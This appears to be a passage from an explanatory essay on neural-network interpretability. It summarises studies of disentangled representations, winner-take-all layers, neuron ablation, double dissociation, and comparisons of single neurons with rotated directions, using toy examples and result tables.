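If decoding cannot distinguish separate directions from separate neurons, the next question is which of the two a given kind of training produces. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) studied networks that had to solve many tasks with one shared layer. Vafidis and colleagues later proved that such networks can disentangle continuous attributes from nonlinear mixtures if the tasks are sufficiently diverse and depend linearly on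 the attributes, according to the summary in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026).

A small example shows why the tasks have this effect. Suppose that a network computes two outputs as weighted sums of its last hidden layer, and that the correct outputs are

t₁ = 2c + s  and  t₂ = c − s

where c is colour and s is shape. Then c = (t₁ + t₂)/3 and s = (t₁ − 2t₂)/3. Since t₁ and t₂ are weighted sums of the hidden activations, c and s are too, so both attributes are linearly decodable from the layer. With only one task, the layer could store 2c + s and nothing else.

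But the argument does not restrict what single neurons encode, because the layers (c, s) and ((c + s)/√2, (c − s)/√2) can both produce t₁ and t₂ exactly. Training on many tasks therefore leads to separate directions, but something else has to determine whether these directions line up with neurons.

Johnston and Fusi proposed a test for entangled encodings that has the same limitation. A decoder learns to distinguish two values of one attribute while another attribute stays fixed, and the researcher then tests it with the second attribute changed. In Gutheil and colleagues' berry example, someone who can tell red berries from green ones of one shape should also be able to do so for other shapes.

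We can try this on the rotated layer by training a decoder for colour on squares alone. The red square has activations (1.41, 0) and the blue square (0, −1.41), so a natural decoder checks whether h₁ + h₂ is positive. This rule also works for crosses, whose sums are 1.41 for red and −1.41 for blue, so the rotated layer passes even though both of its neurons are mixed. The layer (c, c·s) fails because training on squares gives the same rule, but both crosses have a sum of 0.

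### A layer in which neurons compete

Gutheil and colleagues divided the last hidden layer into winner-take-all groups to turn separate directions into separate neurons. In each group, the neuron with the largest weighted sum outputs 1 and all others output 0. A final layer computes the answers to all the tasks from these outputs.

Each task has two classes of objects with different mixes of attribute values, and the network has to give the probability that an object belongs to the first class. Suppose that the classes are equally common, and that 80 per cent of the first class and 20 per cent of the second are red. Being red then adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log-odds of the first class, and being blue subtracts 1.39. If the attributes are independent within each class, the log-odds are the sum of the contributions from each attribute, as in the example with t₁ and t₂.

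Their theorem assumes the following:

- Every attribute has the same number of values, and every combination of values can occur.
- The layer has one group for each attribute, and each group has one neuron for each value.
- The tasks are diverse enough to determine all the attribute values.
- The network predicts every probability perfectly.

Each group then encodes exactly one attribute, and each neuron in the group encodes one value of that attribute. Only the order of the groups, and of the neurons within them, is undetermined.

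Two groups of two neurons have four patterns of winners, and there are 24 ways to assign our four pictures to them. In eight of these, one group encodes colour and the other shape. In another eight, the groups encode colour and the product c·s, and in the last eight, shape and c·s. When a group encodes c·s, a weighted sum cannot recover one of the attributes, so a network that solves the tasks must encode colour in one group and shape in the other. These groups cannot form the rotated layer, because its neurons need three different activations and theirs can output only 0 or 1.

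The researchers first tested this on five attributes with five values each, which a fixed random network turned into 70 input numbers. With 30 tasks, three of five training runs solved every task perfectly, and all three had the predicted encoding. Fewer tasks also worked, down to 20. The paper's general condition requires at least 25 tasks, one for each attribute value. But 20 can be enough because each attribute adds only four independent directions, since the fifth value must be present if the other four are absent. With 15 tasks or fewer, no run reached a perfect solution.

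Competition within groups makes training harder because a small change in the weights usually leaves the winner unchanged, and so doesn't show how to improve them. Gutheil and colleagues added random noise to the choice of winner and used a smooth approximation to calculate the weight changes. Replacing the competition itself with a smooth version failed because the groups then had no clear winner.

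### Coloured dSprites

For pictures, the researchers coloured the dSprites shapes and kept size and orientation fixed. This left four attributes with 29 values in all: three shapes, eight horizontal positions, eight vertical positions and ten colours. These make 1,920 pictures. The network had four groups of ten neurons, so most groups had more neurons than they needed, and it trained on 50 tasks. Five runs gave these results:

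| Run | Average error on the tasks | Values encoded (of 29) | Attributes confined to one group (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.00018 to 0.00019 | All 29 | All 4 |
| 1 | 0.01139 | 28 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00020 | 26 | 2 |

Run 5 solved the tasks almost as well as the three successful runs but had the poorest encoding of all. Good performance therefore does not show how a network encodes the attributes, at least when it has spare neurons. In an earlier run on artificial data, for example, one group had ten neurons for an attribute with only three values, and the network used the extra neurons to store information about a second attribute.

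To discourage such solutions, Gutheil and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the weights between the groups and the outputs. Preliminary runs without this penalty gave weaker results, so the separation on pictures depended on the penalty as well as the competition and the tasks.

The criterion in the third column is also more lenient than our definition of a single-attribute neuron. A value counts as encoded if there is a set of neurons in which at least one is active whenever the value is present and none is active when it is absent. If one neuron is active only for squares on the left and another only for squares on the right, the pair meets the criterion for "square", although both neurons mix shape and position. A layer with a separate neuron for every combination of attribute values would also pass. The fourth column rules out some of these cases, but a group of ten neurons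 that encodes three shapes could still use different neurons for squares in different positions.

### Does the separation help with new tasks?

Gutheil and colleagues also tested whether their encoding makes a new task easier to learn. They trained one classifier on the winner-take-all layer and another directly on the pictures. They then tested both on squares in three colours that no square in the classifiers' training pictures had. Each score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

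| Training pictures | Classifier on raw pictures | Classifier on winner-take-all layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.794 |
| 300 | 0.766 | 0.908 |
| 500 | 0.786 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| 1,500 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

The advantage is large with few pictures and nearly disappears with 1,500. It is also unclear whether separate neurons cause it, because the first classifier started from pixels, while the second could build on a layer already trained on 50 related tasks. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary hidden layer trained on the same 50 tasks. That layer should have separate directions but not necessarily separate neurons.

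In the corresponding test on artificial data, with 4,400 examples, the classifier on the raw input scored 0.917 on both unfamiliar combinations and its own training examples. Its low score on unfamiliar combinations is not evidence that it failed to generalise, because it had not learned the training examples well either.

### Giving red a fixed place

In the experiments above, training determined which neuron encoded which attribute. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a small autoencoder for which the researchers chose in advance where to encode one colour. The network receives a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, passes it through four latent neurons and rebuilds it. During training, a penalty pulls colours labelled "red" towards a chosen point in the latent layer. Other penalties keep each vector of latent activations at length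 1, push different colours apart and draw vivid colours towards the plane of the first two neurons.

The labels were deliberately unreliable. Pure red received its label only about half the time, and similar colours sometimes received it too. Red still ended up in its assigned place, and the other vivid colours formed a colour wheel around the circle.

The first neuron is best described as measuring similarity to red, rather than hue in the strict sense. If red is at (1, 0) and the wheel is perfectly even, green and blue are each a third of a turn away, so the neuron's activation is −0.5 for both. Its activation also depends on how pale or dark a colour is, because less vivid colours lie off the circle.

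A follow-up, *Experiment 2.5*, dropped the penalty that favoured the plane and fixed only red, at (1, 0, 0, 0). Red stayed there, the colour wheel disappeared, and the other hues took up arbitrary positions. The network still rebuilt colours accurately, with a largest squared error of 0.00028. These results come from a single random start. Colour suits the method unusually well because it has only three dimensions and a natural measure of distance, which the researchers name as a limitation. To apply the method to shape, they would first have to decide which shapes count as similar.

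## Removing neurons and rotating the layer to test what the network uses

A neuron's responses show what information it carries, but not whether the rest of the network uses that information. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and all its outgoing weights are 0. It passes every test for a single-attribute neuron, yet changing its activation never changes the output. To find out what a network uses, researchers examine a neuron's outgoing weights or remove the neuron. They can also remove other directions in the layer and compare the effects.

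### Incoming and outgoing weights

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to judge the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Its hidden neurons resembled the bar and edge detectors of the visual cortex, and their role in judging curvature became clear only from their outgoing weights. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function depends on both its receptive field (the inputs it responds to) and its projective field (the neurons it influences).

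For example, a neuron might output max(0, t − u), where t and u are the average brightness of the top and bottom halves of a picture. It responds both to a bright stripe above a dark one and to a smooth ball lit from above, which gets gradually darker towards the bottom. The label "horizontal edge" fits only the stripes. If the neuron's only large outgoing weight leads to an output for curved surfaces, the network uses it as evidence of curvature. In another network, a neuron with the same incoming weights could serve as evidence of stripes.

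A neuron's outgoing weights are easy to interpret when they connect directly to the outputs. In deeper networks, its influence passes through many other neurons, so researchers usually measure that influence by removing the neuron.

### Removing neurons from a small network

Ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero or another fixed value and lets the rest of the network run as before. *exploring toy neural nets under node removal section 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to a tiny network that classifies points as inside or outside a circle.

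A simpler network with hand-picked weights shows what such a test can reveal. It receives a point's coordinates, x and y, and has four hidden neurons:

max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, y), max(0, −y)

The network outputs "inside" if the four activations add up to less than 1. Their sum is |x| + |y|, so the inside region is a diamond, which roughly approximates a circle. If we set the first neuron to zero, the output no longer depends on how far to the right of the centre a point lies, and the right half of the diamond becomes a strip that extends to the right without end.

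The table shows how many answers change with each method of removing the neuron, for points spread evenly over a square from −2 to 2.

| Change to the network | Answers that change | Where they change |
|---|---|---|
| Set max(0, x) to 0 | 18.8% | Right half only |
| Set max(0, x) to its average, 0.5 | 14.1% | Both halves |
| Give max(0, x) a duplicate, halve both outgoing weights, then set one to 0 | 6.3% | Right half only |

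Replacing a neuron's activation with its average has the advantage of changing nothing when the activation is constant. In this network, however, it also causes errors on the left, where the activation should be 0. The last row shows that a duplicate can hide much of a neuron's importance, so a small effect does not mean that the network ignores the attribute. The percentages also depend on the test points. If they were all on the left, setting the neuron to zero would have no effect.

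### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

In an article about *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, DeepMind (2018) compared ablation with a long tradition in neuroscience of studying the effects of damage. The paper tested whether easily interpretable neurons matter more than others, and found that a neuron's class selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing it reduced overall accuracy. *Revisiting the importance of individual units in CNNs via ablation*, a reply from the same year, reported that removing one neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely affecting overall accuracy.

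Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured this damage for each class separately. They used a VGG-16 convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene, and removed neurons from the 512 in its last convolutional layer. Without retraining the network, they tested how well it could distinguish each type of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, removing any one of four neurons did more damage than removing any other. Network dissection had labelled these four as detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

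| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| *Guessing* | *50%* | *0.27%* |

Removing the top four neurons reduced accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0 per cent. The researchers ranked the neurons using the training photographs and measured these effects on different photographs. The pattern was similar for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important neurons reduced its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6 points.

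Overall accuracy barely reflects such damage because only 100 of the 36,500 test photographs show ski resorts. Misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The actual fall was 0.7 points, or about 250 photographs, so most of the additional errors were on other scenes. The network therefore also uses the 20 neurons to recognise other classes.

Bau and colleagues found that neurons important to many classes tended to match their concept labels best. Interpretable neurons can therefore be important even if they seem unimportant when judged by overall accuracy. They also altered photographs imperceptibly to make the network misclassify them, for instance labelling a ski resort as a bedroom. Across more than 1,000 photographs, the neurons whose activations changed most were those that ablation had shown to be important for the correct class and the class the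 network wrongly chose.

None of this proves that the labels are accurate. If the "snow" neuron responded to any large white area, removing it would still make ski resorts harder to recognise.

### Removing neurons from an image generator

Bau and colleagues also removed neurons from a network that generates pictures of churches. They selected the 20 neurons in one layer whose activation maps overlapped most with trees. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

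Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other neurons must also help to draw trees. The researchers found similar evidence in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. One neuron's activation predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but some pictures had large windows even when this neuron was inactive.

In a further test, they raised the activations of 20 "door" neurons at a chosen place in a church picture. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, in a size and style that suited the building, but were almost impossible to add to a tree or the sky. The effect of these neurons therefore depends on what other neurons encode at the same place, and a test at a single place could have suggested that the door neurons do nothing.

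### Double dissociation

A neuron may not be specific to colour even if removing it makes a network worse at naming colours. The removal may make the network worse at every task, or colour may be the harder task. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, express this as a number. They remove two parts of a layer, one at a time, and measure the accuracy on two tasks. Each removal should reduce accuracy on its own task and leave the other unaffected. The double dissociation index is

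max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop)

Suppose a network reports colour and shape from the layer (c, s) of the first section. Removing the colour neuron reduces accuracy on colour from 100 to 50 per cent and does not affect accuracy on shape, while removing the shape neuron does the opposite. The index is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This is the highest possible value if the network is left guessing between two answers, although the formula allows values up to 1.

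In the rotated layer, removing either neuron reduces accuracy on both attributes to 75 per cent. All four drops are 0.25, so the index is 0. But if we instead remove the colour direction, (1, 1)/√2, and the shape direction, (1, −1)/√2, one at a time, the index is 0.5 again. The colour and shape information is just as separable as in the first layer, but removing single neurons does not reveal this.

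### Neurons compared with other directions

If rotating the axes can reveal a separation that no single neuron shows, individual neurons may be no more meaningful than weighted sums of them. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions, or random weighted sums of neurons. The two sets of images seemed equally meaningful. The researchers suggested that information about meaning is in the layer as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

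"Network Dissection" later reached a different conclusion using labelled images. It applied random rotations to a layer and recalculated the overlap scores for the new axes. The rotated layer contained the same information but had far fewer concept detectors. Neurons therefore appear to match concepts better than random directions do, at least by this measure, but a systematic search might find directions that match them better still.

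Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) carried out such a search in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using an early layer with 256 neurons in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. A clustering method sorted the layer's responses into 256 groups, and the centre of each group gave a direction. To score a neuron or a direction, they averaged the pairwise similarity of the five photographs that activated it most. A separate network estimated the similarities, and for early layers its choices agreed moderately well with human judgements.

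The cluster directions scored higher than both the neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder. They were also more predictable in a simulation of the two-photograph task, even for photographs that caused intermediate activations. The improvement was greatest when the simulation compared photographs by colour and smaller when it compared them by category.

A direction can get a high similarity score without encoding a single attribute. In our four-picture example, the colour neuron is equally active for red squares and red crosses, so its top pictures differ in shape. A cluster of only red squares gets a perfect score because its pictures are identical, even though its direction mixes colour and shape.

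In an untrained network, the cluster directions also scored better than neurons, so training alone does not explain their advantage. Training did change what the directions encode. Colour was the best predictor of responses before training, and category labels were the best afterwards.

Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 159 macaque neurons that Higgins and colleagues had compared with β-VAEs. The cluster directions tended to match the β-VAEs' latent neurons better than single brain neurons did. This is compatible with the earlier finding that random weighted sums of brain neurons matched much worse, since single neurons seem to match better than random sums but not as well as carefully chosen ones.

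Klindt and colleagues also suggest why ReLU would make some neurons interpretable. If only one neuron in a layer has a positive weighted sum for some input, the ReLU sets all the others to zero, and that neuron alone has to represent the input. Neurons that are often active alone should therefore be easier to interpret. In the ResNet50 layer, neurons whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer did have lower similarity scores.

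### Whether separately trained networks use the same neurons

If neurons were the natural axes for a set of attributes, two networks trained on the same data should learn similar neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, using small networks that compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. Each feature appeared in about 10 per cent of the inputs. For each size, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

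The researchers could tell from the weights how each neuron mixed the features. They considered only features that both networks represented well and looked for each neuron's closest match in the other network. Almost all the best matches had a correlation below 0.5, so the two networks had spread the same features across their neurons in different ways.

Neurons that mix features differently cannot correlate perfectly. If a neuron in one network encodes a single feature and its best match in the other mixes n independent features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. Comparing networks neuron by neuron can therefore make them look different even when they encode the same information.

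Longon and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the autoencoders' latent neurons instead. The match improved considerably for networks with 16 and 32 hidden neurons but got worse for those with 8, possibly because the two smallest networks had fewer features in common. In larger image classifiers, the match improved in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, but got worse in a middle one. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers' autoencoders may have constructed new features instead of recovering existing ones. At least in the small networks, a list of neuron labels made for one network would not apply to a copy trained from a different random start.

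### Neurons and directions in networks trained on 11 tasks

The earlier experiments on rotated axes compare what directions respond to, while Saha and colleagues tested what happens when such directions are missing. They trained recurrent networks with 256 hidden neurons on 11 tasks that Yang and colleagues used in 2019. Some networks used softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation of ReLU whose output is always positive. Others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. All the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate on every task.

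The main comparison is between two tasks that share no computation. In "Anti", the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it receives two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activation varies within each task. If V_A and V_B are the variances in the two tasks, the fractional task variance is

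(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

The value is 1 for a neuron that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. Saha and colleagues call a neuron specialised if the value is above 0.5 or below −0.5, so its variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other. They found that 74 per cent of the neurons in the softplus networks were specialised, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. Yang and colleagues had found the same difference and concluded that tanh networks lack a modular structure.

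Saha and colleagues then looked for separate directions:

1. Record the hidden activations during both tasks.
2. Apply a linear map to the activations and divide the result into three blocks, one for each task and one for everything else.
3. Train the map so that a weighted sum of each task's block can produce the correct answers for that task.
4. Run the network on new trials. At every time step, apply the map, set one task's block to zero, reverse the map and continue.

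They compared three kinds of map. The most restricted kind only assigns neurons to blocks. A rotation can also use directions that combine neurons, but these must be perpendicular. A general linear map allows directions at any angle, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the layer. For example, if colour changes a layer along (1, 0) and shape changes it along (0.6, 0.8), the two directions aren't perpendicular, so no rotation can use both as axes, but a general linear map can separate them exactly.

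| Parts removed | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing the neurons specialised for one task reduced performance on the other task too much for any dissociation to appear. Training the assignment of neurons to blocks raised the index only to 0.08. The two tasks still depend on partly separate directions.

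The index has a practical maximum of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. A response counts as correct if it is within π/5 of the target direction, so a random response is correct one time in five. If removing a block makes a network respond at random, its accuracy falls from at least 95 per cent to 20 per cent. Relative to that maximum, separation is almost complete in the softplus networks after a rotation, and substantial but partial in the tanh networks.

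The difference between softplus and tanh resembles what Whittington and colleagues' energy argument predicts, which is that neuron axes have an advantage only if activations cannot be negative. But this comparison does not test that argument, because the two functions also differ in other ways, such as whether large activations level off.

### Could the method create the separation it finds?

Since training chooses the directions, a flexible enough map might separate any two tasks. Saha and colleagues checked this with tasks that share most of their computation, comparing DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli and with a version in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings for the general linear map, the index never exceeded 0.052 with softplus or 0.002 with tanh, so the method does not separate every pair of tasks.

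The values of 0.70 and 0.47 in the table are also the highest that the researchers obtained across several block sizes and limits on stretching. During training, they kept the version of each map that scored best on an estimate of the dissociation. These choices probably make the values somewhat too high, but they cannot explain the contrast between 0.47 and 0.002, because the researchers selected the results for the overlapping tasks in the same way. The search for general linear maps was also imperfect. Every rotation is a general linear map, so the search should have found a map that scored at least as high as the rotation, but the rotation scored higher with softplus.

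The most direct controls come from a different task, based on an experiment by Mante and colleagues. A network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context signal indicates which to report. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on this task. General linear maps produced a noticeable dissociation, but single neurons and rotations did not.

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
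|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The index is about 0.28, which is the smaller intended drop (0.314) minus the larger unintended drop (0.036). Because guessing is correct half the time, the highest index possible in practice is about 0.37.

For each network, the researchers also tried 100 random maps that stretched the layer by the same amounts as the trained map, and five maps trained on shuffled answers. In this test, the average index was 0.0009 for the random maps, 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled answers, and 0.261 for the maps trained on the real answers. Flexibility alone therefore does not create the separation in these networks. The researchers did not run these two controls on the networks trained on 11 tasks. For those networks, the evidence against an artefact comes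 from the overlapping task pairs.

The last row of the table shows that the motion and colour blocks do not contain everything the network uses for these judgements. Removing the remaining directions impaired both judgements about equally.

In the same networks, being able to decode an attribute from a direction did not show that the network used that direction. A single direction found by regression predicted the strength of the colour evidence well (R² = 0.76), and another did the same for motion (R² = 0.77). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Other directions evidently carried enough information about colour and motion for the network to perform the task without either one.

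### Content and style in image classifiers

Saha and colleagues also applied the three kinds of map to large image classifiers, looking for separate blocks for content and style. Content includes object shape and scene layout, while style includes texture and colour. The test set had 10,000 pictures, one for each combination of 100 scenes and 100 artistic styles.

For each picture, they found the 99 nearest neighbours within each block and counted how many shared its style or its content. A style ratio of 1 means that the style block is no better than the content block at finding pictures with the same style, and the content ratio works the same way in reverse. These are the results for a vision transformer called Swin-Base:

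| Kind of map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

When the researchers shuffled the content and style labels before training, the ratios stayed close to 1. As expected, the method also failed to separate an image's content from its category, because the content determines the category. Most of the other classifiers gave results similar to Swin-Base, but in ResNets even a general linear map barely separated style from content.

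These results show that content and style information is separable in most of the classifiers, but they don't show that the classifiers use the two separately. To test that, researchers would have to remove the content block and check whether the classifier can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures. Saha and colleagues suggest this experiment as a next step.
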